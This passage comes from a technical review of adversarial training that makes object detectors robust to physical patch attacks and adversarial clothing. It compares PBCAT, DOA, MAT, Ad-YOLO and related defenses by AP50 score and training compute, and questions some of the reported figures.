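In the 100 × 250 box example, the square is 76 pixels wide and each sub-patch is between 9 and 10 pixels wide. The 32 kept sub-patches cover about 2,900 pixels, or 12% of the box.

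DOA's faster version also ranks parts of the image by their gradients, but it uses the ranking to decide where to put the whole rectangle. PBCAT puts the square anywhere on the object and discards the half of it on less sensitive areas.

PBCAT's training patches are much weaker than real ones. Inside a kept sub-patch, a pixel with a brightness of 100 on the 256-level scale can end up anywhere from 36 to 164, and the noise can shift it by up to 4 more levels. A printed patch can turn the same pixel black or white. DOA allowed changes of up to 127.5 levels, about twice as many as PBCAT. The object stays partly visible through a PBCAT patch, which makes training easier, but the detector never trains on fully opaque patterns. Li and colleagues varied the size and layout of the patches but report no test of other brightness limits.

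### Two kinds of adversarial clothing

Li and colleagues trained on COCO, which has 80 object types. They tested mainly on people, with the same hiding patch and two clothing textures used against the noise-trained detectors.

AdvTexture is a pattern that repeats across the cloth, so a camera sees an effective piece of it from any side. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) searches for the best small piece of input to a generator network, then tiles this piece to produce as much pattern as a garment needs. AdvCaT, from 2023, restricts the pattern to shapes and colors that resemble ordinary camouflage. Li and colleagues optimized both textures on 376 background photographs and measured the scores on 130 others.

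All scores in the next table are AP50. The third row for each detector shows how much higher the detector scores when trained with PBCAT than with noise alone.

| Detector | Training | Per-object patch | Hiding patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Normal | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| | Lead over noise alone | 7.1 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 16.8 |
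| FCOS | Normal | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| | Lead over noise alone | 1.1 | 28.1 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| DN-DETR | Normal | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |
| | Lead over noise alone | 0.7 | 32.8 | 16.8 | 56.7 |

PBCAT improved every score, and Faster R-CNN gained the most overall. The normally trained Faster R-CNN missed nearly everyone in adversarial clothing, while the PBCAT-trained version scored well over 50 on both textures.

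Of the other two detectors, FCOS resists AdvTexture fairly well but not AdvCaT, and DN-DETR does the opposite. Under the hiding patch, FCOS scored only 4 points above its normally trained score of 53.9, which is doubtful for the reasons given earlier. Li and colleagues also trained these two detectors on smaller patches, with a brightness limit of 32/255 instead of 64/255, so the uneven results could come from the settings as much as from the architectures.

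PBCAT's lead over noise training is smallest against the per-object patch attack, at about one point on FCOS and DN-DETR. This is surprising, because its patches are the most like those used in training. The attack uses gradients to optimize a separate square for each object in COCO images. The other three attacks must use one pattern that works on many images, and PBCAT helps much more against those. A PBCAT detector would therefore be hardly more resistant than a noise-trained one to an attacker who can tailor a patch to one scene.

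Clean accuracy fell from 96.2 to 95.4 on the Inria pedestrians. On the rendered scenes it rose from 86.4 to 92.5, and noise training alone produced the same increase. People are an easy class to detect, though, and the tables contain no clean score for COCO as a whole, where noise training had lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score by 13 points.

### Checking the numbers

Li and colleagues report an AdvTexture score for Faster R-CNN of 60.2 in the main comparison but 63.3 in two of the ablation tables, although the detector's other scores match. The difference is unimportant, since both numbers are about twice the 30.5 that noise training achieved.

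A more important mistake is in the text, where Li and colleagues name SAC, which scored 57.1 under the hiding patch, as the best defense that does not use adversarial training. Their table gives Jedi 64.4, so PBCAT's lead over these defenses is 13 points, not 20. They also write that noise training beat all of these defenses. It did on both textures, but under the hiding patch it scored 56.1, lower than Jedi and SAC. The version published at the ICCV conference still contains both statements and both AdvTexture scores.

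The scores also depend on the strength of the attacks. Li and colleagues optimized each attack against the finished detector, but for the hiding patch and the textures they kept the settings that the attacks' designers had chosen to fool ordinary detectors. The per-object attack ran for only 200 steps, which may be too few against a hardened model. All of PBCAT's scores are therefore upper limits on its robustness.

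Ready-made patches did even less harm. Two patches from other research groups, optimized on the normal Faster R-CNN, cut its AP50 to 31.7 and 54.4, while the PBCAT version scored 90.9 and 86.3 against them. When patches made on one PBCAT detector were tested on another, scores ranged from 59.9 to 83.1. The attacker in these tests had no access to the deployed detector, so the results are weak evidence of robustness against one who does.

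### What each ingredient contributes

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table below again gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN, with normal training and noise-only training added for comparison.

| Training images contain | Hiding patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
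| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| A random half of the sub-patches, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| The high-gradient half, and noise (full PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone did not help. Adding faint noise to the patches raised the detector's score under the hiding patch from 35.4 to 72.8, and selecting sub-patches by gradient raised it further to 77.6.

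Training with both square patches and noise works much better than noise alone against the hiding patch, but worse against both textures. So adding patches can weaken a detector against attacks that look different from them, and gradient selection turned this loss into a gain. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the noise-only detector is a model that Li, Chen and Hu had released earlier.

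Breaking up the square by using a random half of the sub-patches also raised AdvCaT's score from 19.5 to 47.0, but lowered the other two scores by 11 and 14 points. The gain may have come from the scattered fragments' resemblance to the blotches of a camouflage pattern. The number of changed pixels may also have differed, since a whole square of the same width covers twice the area of the selected half.

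Winter and colleagues also found that a mixture of attacks worked best, but in PBCAT the mixture helped against every attack only when the program also chose the patch areas well.

### Why patches alone failed here

DOA made face and traffic-sign classifiers far more robust by training on patches alone, so the score of 35.4 needs an explanation. Li and colleagues argue that training only on patches does not generalize to other physical attacks. That is consistent with the scores of 1.6 and 0.8 under the textures, but not with the result under the hiding patch, which is a square patch on a person, the kind of attack the detector was trained against.

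Patch-only training can also work on detectors. Ji and colleagues used it to make YOLOv2 more robust, even without a patch class, and Metzen and colleagues used it to make YOLOv3 more robust.

Weak training patches are a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues ran up to 50 attack steps from scratch on every image, while PBCAT reuses gradients from the weight updates and has a tighter brightness limit. A weak search probably also caused image-specific training to fail on Tiny ImageNet.

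Another possible explanation is that adding noise to every pixel helps mainly by preserving robustness the backbone already has. PBCAT starts from a backbone trained to resist noise on ImageNet. According to *FROD* (2023), swapping a robust backbone into a detector is not enough to make the detector robust, because standard training erases the backbone's robustness. Small patches on half of the objects leave most of each image clean, so patch-only training may be close enough to standard training to have the same effect.

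Li and colleagues did not run the two experiments that could distinguish these explanations. If the patches were too weak, patch-only training should work with more steps and a looser brightness limit. If the problem was forgetting in the backbone, patch-only training should work with the backbone's weights frozen.

### Larger training patches

Adversarial clothing covers most of a person, so training on larger patches seems the natural way to prepare for it. Li and colleagues tried three sizes, using a grid of 4 × 4 sub-patches instead of 8 × 8. The second column gives the area of the kept half as a share of a 100 × 250 box.

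| Side of the square, as a share of the diagonal | Area changed | Hiding patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 12% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 26% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 46% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

The middle size did slightly better against the hiding patch but worse against AdvCaT. The largest lost 15 points against the hiding patch and half of its score against AdvTexture, while its score against AdvCaT barely changed.

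The hiding patch has a side of 0.2 times the diagonal, according to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It covers 12% of the example box, the same area as the kept half of the smallest training square. The best training size for this attack therefore covered the same area as the patch or about twice as much.

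Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch without tight limits destroys the information about the object, and that the network lacks the capacity to cope. If the patches in the table's experiment kept their usual limit of 64/255, they probably did not destroy that information, since a person would still recognize most objects under a change of that size. The training task may have become too hard. Doubling the side of the square doubles the largest possible L2 size of the change, and Wu and colleagues' face classifiers stopped learning when the noise limit rose from 8 to 16.

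PBCAT covers a large area of the image with faint changes and limits the strong changes to a small area. Starting with small patches and enlarging them during training might also work, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

### A narrow best setting

PBCAT's results depend a good deal on how the program cuts up and selects the patch.

| Sub-patches | Share kept | Hiding patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
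|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| 16 | 50% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| One per pixel | 50% | 67.4 | 20.4 | 59.4 |
| 64 | 30% | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 70% | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |

Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% cuts the score under AdvTexture by two thirds, to below that of noise training alone. Keeping 30% lowers the score under the hiding patch to 51.3, also below noise training alone. A method that worked for a simple reason would probably be less sensitive to the fraction kept, though some of the variation may be due to chance in training or in the attacks.

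PBCAT's default setting is the best compromise on the same attacks that produce its main scores, so those scores probably overestimate its robustness somewhat. Someone who trained PBCAT on different data, without clothing attacks to tune on, might not find a setting that works as well.

### Clothing without a camouflage rule

AdvCaT has to look like camouflage and AdvTexture has to repeat, which limits what an attacker can do. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also designed PBCAT, dropped both constraints and optimized every pixel of the clothing on the 3D figure, with only a smoothness term to help with printing.

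The Texture3D attack was tested on the noise-trained detectors that serve as the baseline for PBCAT. It lowered AP50 to 5.97 for Faster R-CNN and 5.24 for FCOS. The same detectors scored 93.72 and 91.56 on clothing with random patterns, so an unusual print alone did not cause the drop.

The attacker has to know the detector, since the noise-trained Faster R-CNN still scored 62.65 when Zhang and colleagues optimized the clothing on an undefended detector. The score fell to 11.08 when they optimized the clothing on three detectors together: the undefended one, the noise-trained one and one that clips features. One outfit can therefore work against several defenses.

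Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT. It might do considerably better than the noise-trained detector, since it beat noise training on both restricted textures. But its scores of 60.2 and 56.4 came from attacks that left the noise-trained detector with 30 to 40 points, and Texture3D, a less restricted attack, left that detector with 6. PBCAT's resistance to adversarial clothing in general will remain unknown until someone tests it against Texture3D. Image size may also explain part of the noise-trained detector's drop, because Zhang and colleagues shrank their images to 416 × 416 pixels, while Li, Chen and Hu had trained the detectors on images about 800 pixels on the shorter side.

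### YOLO and the missing comparisons

The hiding patch was first made for YOLOv2, and many practical systems use newer YOLO versions, but Li and colleagues tested none of them. They consider an adversarially pretrained backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of a detector. YOLO networks have custom backbones with no such pretrained version, and training one on ImageNet was beyond the scope of their work. They expect PBCAT to help YOLO detectors once such a backbone exists.

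A robust backbone may not be necessary against patches. Under the hiding patch, MTD did nearly as well without one as AdvOD did with one. Several groups have also trained YOLO detectors on patches, starting from ordinary weights, though often with a large loss of clean accuracy. In *TRACE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of these detectors on COCO images with patches pasted in. On clean images, AP50 fell from 65.8 to 53.8 for YOLOv5 and from 68.1 to 54.0 for YOLOv8.

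Ordinary patch training tends to overfit to the patches it uses, especially in images with several objects. To address this, *TRACE* works on the network's internal features instead of the pixels. It computes how a patch changes the backbone's output, estimates which of these changes come from incidental properties such as the patch's position, angle and brightness, and trains the later layers on corrected features. On YOLOv8, *TRACE* lost 10 points of clean AP50, compared with 14 for training with pasted patches. On YOLOv5, both methods lost the same amount.

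A direct comparison with DOA and MAT is also missing. Li and colleagues left both out because they were proposed for classifiers and would be hard to adapt. That is a fair reason for DOA, whose search handles one object at a time, but a weaker one for MAT, which Metzen and colleagues had already applied to YOLOv3. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of realistic patch attacks, had also included adversarial training of detectors against patches as a baseline defense. PBCAT's comparison therefore shows that it beats noise training, adding a patch class, and nine defenses that filter the input or the features, but not whether mixing in noise works better than generating stronger patches.

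## What generating patches during training costs

The computation needed to generate patches during training depends mostly on how a method searches for them. With MAT, Metzen and colleagues made new patches at every training iteration in about four times the normal training time, though *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, calls this infeasible. Ji and colleagues did not use DOA because they expected it to need too much computation on a detector. Li and colleagues later left both DOA and MAT out of their tests, partly for the same reason.

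### Passes per training step

Nearly all the training time goes into forward and backward passes. Ordinary training needs one of each per image. PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ of each, so adversarial training takes about $K+1$ times as much computation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) gives the slowdown as $K$ times because it doesn't count the passes for the weight update.

The table gives the number of passes for one patched image, including those for the weight update. The DOA rows are calculated for a 70 × 70 rectangle, which has 961 possible positions on a face image.

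| Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Random position, 25 steps | 26 | 26 |
| Full position search, 25 steps | 126 | 26 |
| DOA, exhaustive search, 50 steps | 1,012 | 51 |
| DOA, gradient-guided search, 50 steps | 82 | 52 |
| MAT, best of 5 patches, 5 steps | 11 | 6 |

A backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. The total also depends on how many images are patched and how long training lasts. Rao and colleagues put patches on only half of each batch, so their full search averages 77 passes per image, about 39 times as many as ordinary training. Wu and colleagues ran DOA on faces for 5 epochs, compared with 30 for the normal network. Over the whole run, DOA with the exhaustive search needed about 89 times as many passes as normal training, and DOA with the gradient-guided search needed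 about 11 times as many.

### Does the cost grow with the number of objects?

Li and colleagues use simple formulas to estimate how many passes each method needs on a detector. In these formulas, $n$ is the number of objects in the image, $k$ the number of attack steps, $t$ the number of trial positions and $p$ the number of candidate patches. For an image with 5 objects, they give the following numbers of passes.

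| Method | Formula | Settings | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-optimized patches | $n\,k\,(1+t)$ | 25 steps, 4 trial moves | 625 |
| DOA, gradient-guided | $n\,(t+k)$ | 30 positions, 50 steps | 400 |
| MAT | $n\,(p+1)$ | 5 candidates | 30 |
| PBCAT | 1 | any | 1 |

The factor $n$ assumes that the attack handles the objects one at a time. If the patches share each backward pass, as in PBCAT, optimizing the patterns takes 25 forward and 25 backward passes for any number of objects.

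Trial moves are harder to share, because the total loss does not show which patch's move helped. If the program tests each patch separately, it needs 20 trial passes per step, or 525 forward passes in all. But most terms in a detector's loss belong to a particular object, so the program could move all five patches up at once, run the detector once, and compare each object's terms before and after. This method would reduce the search to 125 forward and 25 backward passes, the same as for a single object. The comparison would be imprecise for overlapping objects, since a patch on one person can affect the box of the next.

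The formulas also count passes inconsistently. PBCAT's single pass includes the weight update, which the other counts leave out. A trial move counts as a full pass although it needs no gradient. For MAT, the formula counts the whole inner search as one pass, but Metzen and colleagues count five forward and five backward passes for the five steps, plus five forward passes to choose the patch. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the computation MAT needs on images with many objects and understate it on images with one.

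Training times for the other methods on COCO can be estimated from noise-only training of Faster R-CNN, which took 34 hours on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards with one forward and one backward pass per step. If training time is proportional to the number of passes, location-optimized training with shared passes and patches on half of the images would take about 55 days on the same machine. MAT would take about 12 days, or less than 6 with the settings that Metzen and colleagues used for traffic lights (three steps and one candidate). So Li and colleagues were right that the position search takes too much compute for most developers, even without the factor $n$, but MAT would have been possible, though slow.

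### Fewer steps from a better start

MAT saves computation by starting each search from a stored patch improved by earlier searches. On Tiny ImageNet, training with it took about two days on one V100 card, compared with 11 hours for normal training. That is about 4.4 times as long, a smaller increase than expected from the pass counts, perhaps because loading data and other fixed work take up part of the 11 hours.

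Metzen and colleagues also write that MAT took only one hour longer than image-specific training with the same number of steps. That seems too short for the full version of MAT, which adds five forward passes to six forward and six backward passes and should take several hours longer. One extra hour would fit the slightly less robust version, which draws a single patch and needs no extra passes.

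MAT also saves computation by using the same image and patch position for all five steps. A universal patch should raise the average loss over many images, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the refined patch overfits to the single image used. They expect this overfitting to be weak for up to about ten steps, and they think the less noisy gradients justify it.

Training against faint noise can also reuse earlier attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries each image's noise over from one epoch to the next, so the attack grows stronger. Image-specific patches would suit this approach because they take little space. Storing an 8 × 8 color patch for each of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images would need less than 10 megabytes. Carrying patches over might also help the image-specific training that failed on Tiny ImageNet, where each five-step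 search started again from random noise.

### Searching for the position first

DOA uses a gray rectangle to choose the position, which avoids running 50 steps of PGD at every position on a face. That would take 48,050 forward passes and 48,050 backward passes. The gradient-guided search and shorter attacks reduce computation further, and the loss of robustness is so small that tests on 40 stop signs can hardly measure it.

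With 7 × 7 squares, the most robust setting took 231 passes per image. The setting with the fewest passes, which used the gradient-guided search and 7 steps, took 28. Their accuracy differs by only four to five signs.

Seven steps were enough partly because Wu and colleagues used larger steps in shorter searches. Each step changed a pixel by 32 brightness levels in the 7-step search and by 4 in the 50-step search. A pixel could move by at least 200 levels in either search, so the shorter one produced a cruder pattern but not a fainter one.

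### Patches made in advance

Preparing the patches before training removes the inner search, so the training run takes about as much computation as usual. Ji and colleagues write that Ad-YOLO requires the same computation as normal training, which is true of the final run but leaves out the patch collection. They report that each model took four V100 cards for four days and each patch took one card for one day, which the table counts once per attack.

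| Step | Calculation | V100-days |
|---|---|---|
| Training models 0 to 3 | 4 models × 4 cards × 4 days | 64 |
| Attacking them | 20 attacks × 1 card × 1 day | 20 |
| Training Ad-YOLO | 4 cards × 4 days | 16 |
| Total | | 100 |

Training an ordinary YOLOv2 takes 16 V100-days, and Ad-YOLO takes about six times as much compute. Ad-YOLO also takes more than model 3, the most robust of the detectors without a patch class. Model 3 needed the four training runs and at most 15 attacks, for a total of at most 79 V100-days.

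Ji and colleagues add that the patches are easy to make in parallel. This saves time but not computation, and only the five attacks on the same model can run in parallel, because each new model trains on patches made against the previous one. The whole sequence takes at least 24 days, compared with 4 for an ordinary detector. A second developer could reuse the finished patches and do only the final training run, but those patches would not target the new detector's weaknesses.

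Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the time needed to generate each patch. On an RTX 4090, the usual method took 49.4 hours to make one hiding patch for YOLOv5, using 23,453 images. Their method, IPG, optimizes the patch for 200 epochs on a random sample of about 550 images, saves it, draws a new sample and continues from the same patch. It made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours per patch. With samples of 250 images, the time fell to 2.1 hours per patch.

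IPG's patches were somewhat weaker than the slow patch, which hid 66.9% of objects. They hid 60.0% on average with the larger samples and 57.9% with the smaller ones. At the slower IPG speed, generating Lee and colleagues' 50 training patches would take about nine days on one card, compared with more than three months by the usual method.

But training on these patches gave the detector little protection against new ones. Patches from the training set hid only 16.2% of objects from the retrained detector, while newly optimized patches worked almost as well against it as against the normal detector. Lee and colleagues had argued that IPG's patches cover more of the detector's weaknesses because the features they produce are more spread out in a two-dimensional plot. The result with new patches suggests that this spread is a poor guide to what a detector learns from training on them.

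*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* also uses a set of patches generated once, before training, by running PGD against the vision network. The paper reports good results against attacks the model had not seen. However, the patches mainly serve to train a policy for exploring a 3D scene, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier or detector that has to answer from a single image.

### A network that generates patches

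*Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) replaced the search with a generator network. The generator takes random numbers and a target class and outputs a 64 × 64 pixel patch in less than a second, whereas the attack of Brown and colleagues can take several minutes. The program crops the patch to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image and pastes it at a random position.

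Training starts with a classifier that already works on ImageNet. The generator trains alone until its patches fool the classifier about 80% of the time, and then the two networks train in turn. The classifier's loss has three terms: one for patched images, one for clean images, and one for clean images of the target classes. Without the third term, the classifier could resist "toaster" patches by never predicting "toaster".

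Each round therefore needs about four forward and four backward passes through the classifier, one of each to update the generator and three of each to update the classifier, plus a small amount of computation to run the generator. Gittings and colleagues report a training time of two to three hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a much older card than those used for MAT or PBCAT. This excludes the original training on ImageNet.

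They tested three networks against Brown and colleagues' attack, optimizing the patches on either the original network or the defended one. The table gives accuracy by the share of the image the patch covers.

| Network | Patch area | Original network | Defended, patch made on original | Defended, patch made on defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 10% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG-19 | 25% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
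| Inception-v3 | 10% | 6.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 1.4% | 54.1% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 10% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

The last column shows robustness against an attacker who knows the defended network. When patches cover 10% of the image, the defense still helps a great deal. At 25%, VGG-19 classifies only one image in seven correctly. Hiding part of the object explains little of this drop, because patches of the same size made on the original network left accuracy at 49.5%.

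The generator probably learns to make only a limited range of patches, and an attacker who optimizes each patch directly can find others. The classifier may also have had too little time to adapt. More training might help, but it would reduce the computation saved.

Before Vax-a-Net, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that using a generator to produce training noise is slower than standard training, and that it is hard to build a generator expressive enough for a dataset like ImageNet. Their criticism concerns noise tailored to each image. A universal patch is easier to generate because it is a small pattern that does not depend on the image.

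### One backward pass for weights and patch

Shafahi and colleagues proposed free adversarial training, the method that PBCAT uses. It uses the gradients from each backward pass to update both the attack and the model's weights, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the attack's backward passes only to update the attack.

1. Run the network on a batch of images with the current perturbation added.
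2. Run one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Update the perturbation to raise the loss, and clip it to the allowed range.
5. Repeat the cycle $m$ times on the same batch, then move to the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the last one.

To keep the total number of updates constant, the program divides the number of epochs by $m$. Each image then appears in fewer epochs, but several times in a row in each one. In each cycle, the network trains on a perturbation computed with the weights it had before the last update. This matters little as long as the updates are small.

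Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 with faint noise. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

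Free training with eight repeats matched the robustness of 7-step PGD training in a seventh of the time. Clean accuracy falls as the number of repeats grows, and going from eight to ten lowered it by two percentage points without improving robustness.

PBCAT repeats each batch eight times. Its additions to noise-only free adversarial training still increased training time on eight RTX 3090 cards.

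| Detector | Noise only | PBCAT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 | 44 | 29% |
| FCOS | 26 | 38 | 46% |
| DN-DETR | 32 | 48 | 50% |

Li and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to choosing the patch areas, which their program does on the CPU instead of the GPU, and expect a better implementation to reduce it. They also say PBCAT requires an amount of computation comparable to standard training, but they don't report a training time for a normally trained detector. They train for the equivalent of 48 epochs, while developers commonly train Faster R-CNN on COCO for 12 to 36.

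This saving leaves the patch search only eight updates per batch. Larger steps would allow stronger contrast but not more updates. Rao and colleagues found that doubling the number of search steps from 25 to 50 made their CIFAR10 network much more robust, which suggests that opaque patches need longer searches than faint noise. Free training can't easily provide longer searches, because if each batch were repeated 50 times, PBCAT's 48 epochs would not cover all of COCO once.

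Training with a full 25-step search would show whether short searches explain why PBCAT's patch-only training failed. But each search step adds 34 hours to training, so the run would take about five weeks on eight GPUs.

Other fast methods use a single attack step. Mądry and colleagues saw such training fail, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on whole-image noise, calls this failure catastrophic overfitting. UAT's failure on Tiny ImageNet looks similar. One-step MAT did much better, probably because its large pool kept the training patches varied.

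### The robust backbone

PBCAT's 44 hours do not include training its starting point, a ResNet-50 that another group had adversarially trained on ImageNet and released. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects that trained such networks, one on 53 P100 cards and the other on 128 V100 cards. With free training, they needed two days on four P100 cards to reach 40% accuracy against PGD on ImageNet.

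Adversarially trained ResNet-50 backbones already exist, but developers of YOLO detectors would have to train their own. The extra compute might be modest, judging by the eight P100-days that Shafahi and colleagues reported. PBCAT itself takes nearly 15 RTX 3090-days on Faster R-CNN, and the RTX 3090 is a faster card than the P100. However, a YOLO backbone trained with so little compute might pass on less robustness than the one PBCAT used.

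## Patterns, sizes, shapes and positions absent from training

An attacker chooses a patch's pattern, size and position, so the patch used against a deployed model will differ from those in its training images. In tests so far, unfamiliar patterns have harmed performance far more than unfamiliar shapes or a second patch. Larger patches also harm performance, partly because they hide more of the object. Evidence is thinnest on unfamiliar positions, because several groups kept patches out of the same parts of the image in both training and testing.

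### A benchmark with 94 patches

Zheng and colleagues ran 13 attacks against 11 detectors. They optimized each patch with full access to the detector and pasted it into 1,000 photographs from Inria and COCO. The resulting Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset contains 94 patches and 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labeled person carries a patch.

The collection is less varied than these numbers suggest. Eight of the attacks account for 88 of the patches, with one patch per attack for each detector. Three of those eight are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two more are versions of AdvTexture.

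Ad-YOLO is the only defense in the benchmark that trains the person detector itself on patches, but to treat all the defenses alike, Zheng and colleagues turned its "patch" boxes into a mask and blanked out the masked area for the detector under attack. The scores therefore measure how well Ad-YOLO finds patches for another detector, and give little evidence of whether its own "person" boxes would survive the attack.

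The table gives AP50 for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defense | Clean images | Average under attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not given |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
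| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |

Ad-YOLO came fifth of the nine defenses without a formal guarantee. NutNet, which came first, uses a network that learns to reconstruct only clean images, so it needs no adversarial patches for training. It blanks out the parts of an image it reconstructs badly. PAD did nearly as well but takes about 30 seconds per image.

Ad-YOLO's reported gain of 32 points over no defense is probably too high. Zheng and colleagues give individual scores for five of the eight main attacks. On those five, Ad-YOLO averages 65.1 and NutNet 76.5, close to their overall averages, but the undefended detectors average 51.9, far above their overall score of 30.74. If both sets of scores cover the same detectors, 30.74 cannot be an average over the eight attacks, because the average would be 32.4 even if the other three attacks hid everyone. It may instead be the score under the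 strongest attack. On the five attacks, Ad-YOLO gained 13 points over no defense and NutNet gained 25.

The worst-case score of 26.59, which comes from the transformer-based detector DDETR, is too high because it leaves out two clothing attacks. Ad-YOLO scored 18.29 against AdvCloak and 8.19 against AdvTshirt.

### Natural-looking patches

Some attacks disguise the patch as an ordinary picture. GNAP searches an image generator's inputs for one whose output looks natural and fools the detector. DM-NAP does the same with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. In the benchmark, both produce pictures of dogs.

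The table gives the undefended AP50 and the number of points each defense added.

| Attack | No defense | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +19.73 | +42.64 | +31.46 |
| AdvTexture | 44.41 | +19.91 | +23.79 | +35.75 |
| Hiding patch of Thys and colleagues | 33.89 | +23.45 | +40.47 | +38.43 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | +2.00 | +7.78 | +7.02 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.93 | +2.78 | +10.09 |

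Ad-YOLO added only one or two points against the GNAP and DM-NAP patches, which are dog pictures, mostly because it didn't locate them. Its masks had an IoU of 4.6% with the GNAP patches and 1.8% with the DM-NAP patches, compared with 18% to 36% for the other three attacks.

The small gains against GNAP and DM-NAP also reflect how weak these attacks are. An undefended detector scores above 70 against them, which leaves a defense about 20 points to recover. Ad-YOLO recovered roughly 40% of the points lost to the hiding patch, 10% of those lost to GNAP and 4% of those lost to DM-NAP. It is clearly worse against natural-looking patches, but the disguise doesn't help someone who only wants to avoid detection. Ad-YOLO scored 57.34 against the hiding patch and 75.48 against the GNAP dog patch, so the hiding patch still hid more people.

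### Fine detail or data distribution

Earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches evade defenses because they contain less of the fine, high-contrast detail typical of adversarial patterns. Zheng and colleagues measured the fine detail in both kinds of patch and found little difference. They argue that the cause is the data distribution, because a network that learns to find patches learns what its training patches look like and misses patches that look different.

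Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features a standard network extracts from them. A score of 0 means the features match, and higher scores mean the sets differ more. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, Zheng and colleagues measured an FID of 57 between T-SEA and the hiding patch, and about 150 between either of these and GNAP or DM-NAP.

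This alone is weak evidence, because a picture of a dog will always differ from an abstract pattern, whether or not it is adversarial. The AdvTexture patch made against YOLOv2 is an exception that supports the account better. It looks nothing like a natural picture, but its distance is 142 from the hiding patch and 163 from T-SEA, which are only 63 apart. It also evaded NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. On YOLOv2, NAPGuard scored 72.87 against T-SEA and 47.48 against AdvTexture. A patch can therefore evade these defenses by being unusual, even if it doesn't look natural.

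Not every natural-looking patch is an outlier by this measure. The GNAP patches made against YOLOv2 are only 90 to 97 away from T-SEA and the hiding patch.

### Retraining on more patches

Zheng and colleagues retrained three defenses on APDE to test whether a wider collection of training patches helps against unfamiliar ones. They left AdvCloak and AdvTshirt out of the training set and used them as unseen attacks. Both attacks produce patterns for clothing and simulate how cloth distorts them. The table gives AP50 before and after retraining.

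| Attack | In training set | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | yes | 51.82 → 71.61 | 66.61 → 72.47 | 83.61 → 86.31 |
| AdvTexture | yes | 58.16 → 71.36 | 63.49 → 70.91 | 68.51 → 85.30 |
| Hiding patch | yes | 56.53 → 73.29 | 65.54 → 72.07 | 78.45 → 85.10 |
| GNAP | yes | 70.03 → 76.86 | 72.94 → 78.52 | 78.96 → 85.42 |
| DM-NAP | yes | 68.50 → 76.48 | 69.26 → 76.83 | 71.37 → 85.71 |
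| AdvCloak | no | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.21 → 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | no | 34.27 → 64.47 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

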